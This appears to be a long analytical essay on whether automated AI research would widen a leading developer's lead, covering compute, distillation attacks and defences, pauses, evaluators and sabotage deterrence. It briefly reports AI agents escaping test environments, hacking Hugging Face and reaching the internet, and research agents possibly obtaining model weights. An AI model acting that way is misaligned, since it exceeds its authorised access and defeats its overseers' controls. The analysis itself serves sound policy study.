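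The table is also old for this industry, where OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years before the table's date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so Anthropic has probably closed some of the gap, though spending is only a rough measure of how many chips a company has.

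### Revenue that buys chips

A leader short of chips can try to buy more. Better models bring in customers, whose spending pays for chips to build better models. This second feedback loop could work even if the software loop died out.

Anthropic's growth shows how an AI company can expand its computing power with money that others borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Campbell Hutcheson, describes the financing of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Google and the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped.

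Much of this borrowing came before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion by May 2026, so lenders were financing chips on the strength of expected sales. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. A developer that investors expect to win can therefore get chips before it has won, which strengthens the loop.

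However, the loop is slow. Lenders release the money for the TPUs in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the machines arrive. If automated research gave a developer a big advantage in January, most of the chips it could buy as a result might not be running until the following year. Software could go through many rounds of improvement in that time, so the chips would do more to maintain a lead than to create one.

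Commercial success also takes up chips that could be used for research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April because its servers could not keep up with demand. At OpenAI, the share of computing power going to research and training fell from 2024 to 2025.

Chips have also started to move towards the developers who can earn the most from them. SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, both rivals of its own AI developer, SpaceXAI. If this spread, a leader could gain chips from its rivals. A leader could also lose chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, and Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

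### Chip supply, power and export controls

Total supply is growing quickly, but a developer can't make it grow much faster on demand. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s a quarter, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala attributes the 2025 limit on AI chip production to advanced packaging (assembling a chip's parts into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that yearly spending on AI infrastructure is already near $1 trillion, so a further acceleration would require dramatic changes to the economy.

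A leader could still take a larger share of the world's existing computing power. The five developers in the table together used about 6 million H100 equivalents, out of a world total of about 20 million implied by Google's quarter share. A developer with enough money could outbid other chip users for several years before world supply limited it.

Power and building sites take longer to arrange than loans. Hutcheson notes that an empty field can't replace a site with permits and a large grid connection, which is why Anthropic's data centres are spread over five projects and several developers. The technology news site The Information argues that capital is the main bottleneck, citing Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Epoch's case is stronger for the near term because it is based on loans that lenders actually made, but The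 Information may turn out to be right at ten times the scale.

Export controls restrict the chips and chipmaking equipment that Chinese companies can buy, so a compute limit would hurt Chinese developers most. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to improve its AI hardware substantially by 2030, but the controls block its most important ways of scaling up. The revenue loop is also weaker in China, where the six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

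Suppose that progress everywhere is proportional to the number of chips, and a follower has a fifth as many as the leader. The follower then makes a fifth as much progress, and its lag in calendar time grows by almost ten months every year. It could avoid this only by copying what the leader had already found.

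## How fast would the leader's discoveries reach its rivals?

A follower with fewer chips can keep up only by learning from the leader, so it matters how the leader's discoveries reach its rivals. Rivals can read its papers, hire its staff, study its products, train their own models on its models' answers, steal its code, or use its AI for their own research. They can also make the same discoveries themselves. The earlier equation for a follower that learns from the leader used a single fixed imitation rate for all of this. Automated research would probably change that rate by strengthening some of these channels and weakening others.

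### Published papers

Reading a paper takes much less work than repeating the research behind it. If one research idea in fifty works, the developer that finds it must run about fifty experiments, but a rival that reads about it needs only one or two. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the leading developers still build their language models on it.

The leaders now publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Anthropic also kept details from rivals when it redacted METR's report. Followers have been more open. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1.

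Automation would probably further reduce how much rivals learn from published research. Companies let researchers publish partly because good ones want credit for their work and may leave if they can't get it. A company wouldn't need to publish an AI system's research to keep using the system.

### Staff who change employer

Employees who move to a rival bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and which settings made a method work. This knowledge is part of what Meta was trying to buy in 2025 when it offered rivals' researchers $100 million. Developers have responded by telling each employee less. In July 2025 Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported that only OpenAI staff with clearance for the o1 project could discuss it.

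If AI systems did most of the research, staff who left for a rival would take less knowledge with them. An engineer who leaves today might remember the dozen changes that helped the last model most. If AI agents had made ten thousand small changes, nobody would remember them all, and a rival couldn't learn them by hiring the agents.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the think tank RAND, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. As long as people choose the research direction, an employee who leaves can tell a rival which direction worked. The rival's AI agents could then work out the details, so one hint might help the rival more than it would now.

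### What a product gives away

A released product shows rivals that something is possible, and its price, speed and mistakes give hints about how it works. OpenAI's first o1 models, released in September 2024, showed how much reasoning could improve a model. OpenAI hid the reasoning and did not publish the method, but DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. R1 is an imperfect example of learning from a product alone, because American agencies accuse DeepSeek of training it on the outputs of American models.

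With automated research, a rival could test many more guesses about how a product works. But the leader could keep its best model inside the company, and rivals would then learn little about its newest methods from its public products.

### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged it a breach of contract when Chinese companies distilled American models.

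In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
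| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign to copy its models' answers while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying can therefore start within a day of a release, though training a new model on the copied answers takes longer.

The Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges were large enough to matter. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimates that they contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while Lambert's own team used 20 billion for a comparable stage of training its open model, Olmo 3. But he warns that training on another model's outputs is tricky and sometimes makes the student model worse. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence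 called the gains "meaningful" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, although the company could not measure them precisely.

The American government made a stronger claim in September. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), distillation is the core of six Chinese developers' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which can't show how much of a model's ability came from copying. Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1.

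They also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and K3 was out in July, so the data can only have affected the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot denied in July that it had made K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

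OpenAI disclosed a different kind of campaign, which targeted its models' protected reasoning, the hidden working they produce before answering. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity from more than 15,000 users in all. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July.

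CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence. OpenAI also did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. Even if all 16,000 requests had worked and each had returned 25,000 tokens, the total would be 400 million, or 2% of what Lambert's team used. Hidden reasoning is more valuable per token than ordinary answers, but those two days alone could not have given Moonshot a frontier model.

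### A finished skill without the research behind it

Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, compares distillation to working from a dish without its recipe, since the copier has the original model's answers but not the research, computing power and data that went into it. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar point in arguing that distillation isn't theft, because the copier never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

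Distillation can teach a student model a skill its teacher has, such as finding and fixing bugs in a program, but the follower still doesn't learn which experiments failed, how the leader built its training data or what the leader will try next. The follower also needs a good model to start from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the student's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it.

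Copiers can get more than finished answers, though. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train its own model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on practice tasks. In Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI describes Chinese developers combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. A follower needs a fairly capable research operation of its own to do all this.

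Automated research would blur the line between a model's skills and the research behind them, because doing AI research would itself be a skill. A follower that distilled this skill would get a better researcher but would still lack the discoveries the leader's AI had already made. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in June that Chinese developers were distilling each new American generation just as AI might start to speed up AI development. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training.

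### How well the defences work

In November OpenAI reported a large improvement in its defences against attempts to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

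On these averages, a successful extraction used to take about two attempts and now takes about 110. OpenAI also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, so attackers who try repeatedly lose accounts as well as money. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and attackers could do better than the average by choosing the attack that works best or by finding a better method than OpenAI's automated ones.

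Even if a leader hides its model's reasoning, rivals can still train on the visible answers. To test how much hiding it helps, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's coding and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it was ahead only when both copies could use the most computing power tested, and it did worse when they had less. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to reduce what leaks without coming close to stopping it.

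Anthropic claims similar success. It said in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured this itself and only on its own platform, so the figure would miss distillers who switched to other platforms.

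IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information that Anthropic's defences pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, and that they relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. The report is based on anonymous sources, and no published technical evidence confirms it. But one would expect such a switch while two developers are about equally capable, because a copier can use whichever is less protected. If one developer pulled far ahead, rivals could copy its newest skills only from its own models, so its defences would matter much more.

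### Using the leader's AI for research

A rival can also use the leader's product directly. NSA, CISA and the FBI reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its software development. This is quicker than distillation because it needs no training run.

Developers try to keep rivals from using their models to catch up. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from using Claude, at a cost it estimated in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. But these bans are hard to enforce when rivals can buy access through resellers and fake accounts.

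Automation makes rivals' use of the leader's models a much more important way for its advances to reach them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI has released to outsiders, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. If rivals can use a model like that, the leader is selling them research labour.

With the leader at three times the old pace, the earlier equation gave a gap of about 1.4 years of progress. If the leader's product doubled the follower's own pace, the gap would settle at about 0.7 years.

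Rivals can use only the models the leader has released, though, while the leader works with its unreleased ones. The longer a developer waits to release a model, the less its released models help rivals catch up.

### Theft of code or weights

A rival that stole the leader's weights would immediately have a working copy of the leader's model, without having to distil it skill by skill. Stealing code and experiment records could also reveal the research process, which distillation can't. Either theft would be most valuable once AI does the research, because a stolen model could be run as a research team on the thief's chips. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies, and the stolen model would become outdated sooner if the leader was improving quickly.

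Automation also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research systems already have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI considers whether research agents could obtain model weights themselves. Developers are tightening security in response. In August 2026 OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its most capable models, along with isolated testing environments. These measures make theft harder, but outsiders can't tell from them how likely it is to succeed.

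### Finding the same thing independently

Rivals with similar methods, data and chips often reach the same result without copying. The best evidence from 2026 is that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step hacking test within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 on millions of its answers. Ideas learned through staff or papers would also have taken more than a few weeks to turn into a finished model. The two companies probably developed the capability separately, though both drew on years of shared research.

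Any rival that also automated its research would rediscover the leader's findings sooner. Its AI researchers would probably have read much the same literature as the leader's, and might try many of the same ideas in a similar order. But they would need chips to test those ideas, so a rival with few chips would gain much less.

### The falling cost of an old capability

However the knowledge spreads, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to an existing level falls 16- to 60-fold a year. To measure the decline, MIRI took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given benchmark score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them for each score.

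The median line gave 16-fold, and a weighted average with subjective weights gave 60-fold. MIRI expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the analysis overestimated this kind of progress but agreed that the older figure of threefold was too low. One reason is that the older figure covers only the first stage of training and leaves out distillation and later training.

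These rates give a rough idea of how long a follower with fewer chips would have to wait. If it can train with a fifth of the leader's computing power, it can match the leader's model once the computing power needed to train an equally capable model has fallen fivefold.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Compute needed after six months | Wait for a fivefold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 58% | 18 months |
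| 10-fold (Ho, Epoch AI) | 32% | 8 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 25% | 7 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI, expectation) | 22% | 6 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 13% | 5 months |

The middle rows are close to the measured Chinese lag of six or seven months. That may be partly because fast followers' efficient models helped set the cost trend.

Catching up cheaply doesn't bring the follower to the frontier, however. After six months it can afford to build the model the leader had six months ago, but by then the leader has spent its larger budget on something better. The follower can repeat this forever and stay six months behind. Costs also fall only for capability levels that someone has already reached, and some of the fall may come from distilling the leader's own models.

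If automation made the leader ten times as fast while costs kept falling 20-fold a year, the follower would still be about six months behind, but those six months would contain more than five years of progress at the old pace. If costs also fell ten times as fast, so that a 20-fold fall took about five weeks, the follower would be less than three weeks behind. The capability gap would then stay at about half a year of progress at the old pace, the same as before automation. So the gap grows only if automation speeds up the leader's progress more than it speeds up catching up.

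### Would copying speed up as much as research?

A follower has to test borrowed ideas on its own chips, and the number of tests it needs depends on how precisely it knows what the leader found. In the earlier example, the leader runs about fifty experiments for each idea that works. A follower with a fifth of the chips can run ten in the same time. If it knows exactly which idea to try, two tests may be enough, and it can adopt everything the leader finds. If it knows only that the leader has a better way of training on long tasks, it may need twenty tests, in which case it will fall behind.

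Papers and former employees can tell a follower what to test, but automation would probably make both less useful as sources. A product's behaviour or answers give a vaguer idea of what the leader did. So a follower could have better AI researchers but less information about the leader's work. The leader might also make discoveries faster than anyone could test them, particularly if many of the discoveries worked only with its own code and data.

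On the other hand, rivals' automated researchers could read every paper and check every rumour as soon as it appeared, and reproduce in hours a result that would take people weeks. Rivals would also make more discoveries themselves. The table uses the earlier equation to show how much the imitation rate matters, assuming the leader moves at ten times the old pace and the follower's own research hasn't sped up.

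| Time for imitation alone to halve a gap | Gap, in years at the old pace | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 | 16 months |
| 6 months (the earlier assumption) | 6.5 | 8 months |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 4 months |
| 18 days | 0.65 | 3 weeks |

In the last row, imitation is ten times as fast as assumed earlier, which matches the leader's speedup. A follower that hadn't automated its own research would be very unlikely to imitate that quickly on the chips it already had.

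So far, developers with similar resources seem able to keep up even when the leaders share little. By late November 2026, thezvi reported, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on Epoch's index, even though Anthropic had been moving faster and had kept the reasons secret. Such companies seem to keep up mainly by rediscovering each other's findings, which they would do faster as their own research sped up.

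Chinese developers are more exposed than American rivals because they have fewer chips for rediscovering results themselves. ChinaTalk estimated that their lag would roughly double if they couldn't follow American work, and better defences against distillation and longer delays before release would both make that work harder to follow. If automated research widens any lag in calendar time, it will probably widen theirs first, but an American developer that automated late and lost access to its rivals' models could fall behind in the same way.

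## Would developers and governments let a large lead stand?

A developer can choose how long to keep a model to itself, and it can pause training. Governments can push it either way. In 2026 the leading companies made both kinds of choice several times.

### Keeping the strongest model at home

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview working by April 2026 but didn't make it generally available. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and patch flaws in their software before attackers had equally good tools.

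OpenAI restricted some of a model's capabilities instead. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber features. In October, according to The Next Web, OpenAI also published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but rivals couldn't distil the model or use it in their own research.

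Hacking tools are dangerous, so safety is a good reason for the first two restrictions, which also serve a commercial interest. A released model earns revenue that pays for chips, but rivals can copy it and rent it as a research assistant.

If rivals learn only from the leader's released models, holding each model back for three months adds three months to their calendar lag. At the old pace, that widens the gap by three months of progress. At ten times the old pace, it widens the gap by two and a half years of progress, which would raise the gap in the earlier example from about 6.5 years to 9. The real effect would be smaller because rivals also rediscover things for themselves.

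A developer that withholds its newest model will lose many customers if a rival sells one that is equally good. It would lose far fewer if no rival had one, because it could sell its previous generation, which would still be the best on the market, and use the newest only for its own research. So a developer that already has a large lead gives up less revenue by withholding models to widen it.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists a growing gap between internal and public models among the risks of automated research. Some proposals to slow AI development would widen that gap. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public,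 according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from misuse but leave the leader free to pull ahead in private.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses followed security failures. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

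| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
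| OpenAI, autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

None of these stopped a company's research altogether. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued through the summer, though it also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The September pause was broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments, where they found unknown software flaws and escaped to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with its frontier models cut off from the internet during training.

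OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised it to do, Bloomberg (2026) reported.

Anthropic's delay was different because, Amodei says, no incident prompted it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. The training delay gives rivals time to catch up, but the pause in releases gives them less to learn from. Anthropic could therefore lose some of its lead in training while protecting some of its lead in research.

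### Proposals to slow everyone

One company's pause helps its rivals, so most proposals aim to slow several companies at once. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

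Fist and colleagues checked the letter's reasoning. They found some evidence that developers were getting close to automating their research, but thought the case for the danger, and for the value of being able to slow down, rested more on qualitative arguments. They suggested deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky. A developer that did such research would get incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. Using them to serve customers would slow the leader's research and narrow the gap between its internal and public models.

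In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with governments such as China's. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him. Amodei also wanted tighter limits on chips and distillation, so that China could not use the slowdown to overtake.

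The same month, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the pace of AI progress, including Chan, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that some of the paper's tentative extrapolations had AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that recent trends continue, which is what the dispute over computing power is about. But it matters that senior people from the two leading rivals signed the same warning, since neither company could slow down safely without the other.

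On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total twelve weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total one to one and a half years, close to what Amodei said he wanted. Even that overstates the delay, because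 people and older models would keep working during each wait.

The effect of such a rule on a lead would also depend on its wording. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law did the same, the leader would have to wait after each new model, but a follower that only matched it might not. OpenAI's rivals took six to twelve weeks to match its best models between October 2025 and June 2026, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up the whole lead. If every developer had to wait after every new model, their order would stay the same.

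### Did pausing cost anyone the lead?

The pauses did not visibly set OpenAI back. After the summer pauses it released GPT-6 Astra, which ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index in early September. It then lost 11 days of frontier training and dropped the October release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and Bloomberg reported OpenAI's claim that it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. By late November the two companies' best models were nearly level on Epoch's index, though Anthropic still led on Artificial Analysis' index.

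This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was also pausing some of its work in the summer. The pauses were shorter than the usual lag between the two companies, and nobody knows where OpenAI would have been without pausing.

Google may have gained from its rivals' pauses. In June it was months behind on Epoch's index. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google claims first place for the last of them on a coding index. Google's enormous supply of chips may explain its progress better than the pauses do. Still, a developer that slows down needs to consider every rival that could take its place.

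Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". It is at least half the time rivals took to match OpenAI's models, but less than a quarter of the six to seven months by which Chinese developers trailed. At twice the old pace, six weeks would bring about as much progress as three months did before. But Anthropic can use the time to improve the methods and data for the delayed run, so the finished model may arrive less than six weeks late.

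Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter post *AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a developer that can pause without losing its investors can keep buying chips.

Permanent safeguards could slow a developer more than pauses would. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20% extra computing power on the work it monitors. If all its research consisted of such work and were limited by computing power, OpenAI would get a sixth less research from the same chips, losing two months every year to a rival that monitored nothing. The true loss should be smaller because experiments and training also use chips, but it would recur for as long as the rival refused to monitor its models.

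### Evaluators, the accord and China in late November

A government would have to know about a widening lead before it could act on it. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer and see its internal systems, come closest to giving governments that information.

METR was the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic when the arrangement began in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

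On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements that give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire narrower access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups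 but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

These first assessments at OpenAI concern alignment and safeguards, and none is meant to measure how far OpenAI's internal models are ahead of anyone else's. The best outside evidence about a widening lead therefore still covers only one company.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits them to outside assessment but has no legal force. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Amodei praised the channel in his November essay. It could help after an accident but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

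Governments showed little wish to go further. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, a law was more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but Trump could veto it. Some legislators wanted much more than a slower pace. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

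### What a state could do about a runaway leader

A government could merge the leading projects. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first. Antitrust law makes private mergers of this size difficult, so a government would probably have to arrange one. Merging OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would close any gap between them. But together they had about 2.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025, so if computing power determines how fast research goes, the merged project could pull away from other projects much faster than OpenAI could.

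A government could also take control of a company without merging it with another. A mild form of control is Amodei's proposed law, which would let regulators block a model's release, training run or internal use. If a rule stopped models above a set level of capability until their safety improved, the leader would be held at that level while followers kept advancing, and the lead would close fairly quickly. In the strongest form, a government could take over the developer's research and decide who used the results. The lead would then remain, but the government would control it.

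Restricting chips works well only for governments that control the supply. The United States and its allies can slow Chinese developers, and Fist and colleagues recommend tighter controls as a way of extending the American lead. China can't slow an American leader this way. So the restriction that governments actually use widens American developers' lead over Chinese ones.

### Threatening sabotage

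A state that can't regulate the leader, outbid it or cut off its chips might threaten to sabotage its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later took charge of Meta's AI models, argued that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals. It may overpower them if it succeeds, and it endangers everyone if it loses control of the system. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, and a state that expects sabotage has reason not to start. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

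The threat would escalate in steps, from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then open attacks on power supplies, and finally strikes on data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, which makes the threat plausible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to agree on the steps in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to grow into a war.

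A main objection, raised by the policy researcher Jason Ross Arnold in his reply *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a rival state has to notice the race before it is over. A lead from automated research could grow without any new building or unusually large training run, and a leader that withholds its models hides the best public evidence. Even OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up, a three-month lead would grow to a year within three months, so a foreign intelligence service would have very little time to notice, convince its government and act.

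The nuclear comparison is also doubtful. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before any attack, on ambiguous evidence, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. The leading country might reasonably doubt that a rival would bomb a data centre because of a rising benchmark score. If it did believe the threat, it might bury its data centres, spread its work across many sites and hide its progress, which would make the first problem worse.

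Sabotage might not undo the lead either. Destroying chips would slow a leader whose progress depended on them, but copies of its model and the discoveries behind it could survive elsewhere. Such an attack would work best when computing power was the main limit on progress, which is also when a lead is least likely to grow faster and faster.

The strongest reply is that even an uncertain threat can matter. A covert cyberattack is cheaper and easier to deny than a missile, and a government that sees even a modest chance of losing its data centres may prefer an agreement. Such an agreement would need a way to check what each side's chips are doing. Fist and colleagues recommend that the American government and industry build a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation.

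## How would the size of the lead change the risk of concentrated power?

A government would have reason to take over or sabotage a leading developer only if the developer could turn its lead into power over other people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, in which a project's technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). Seizing control of a single country would require a much smaller advantage.

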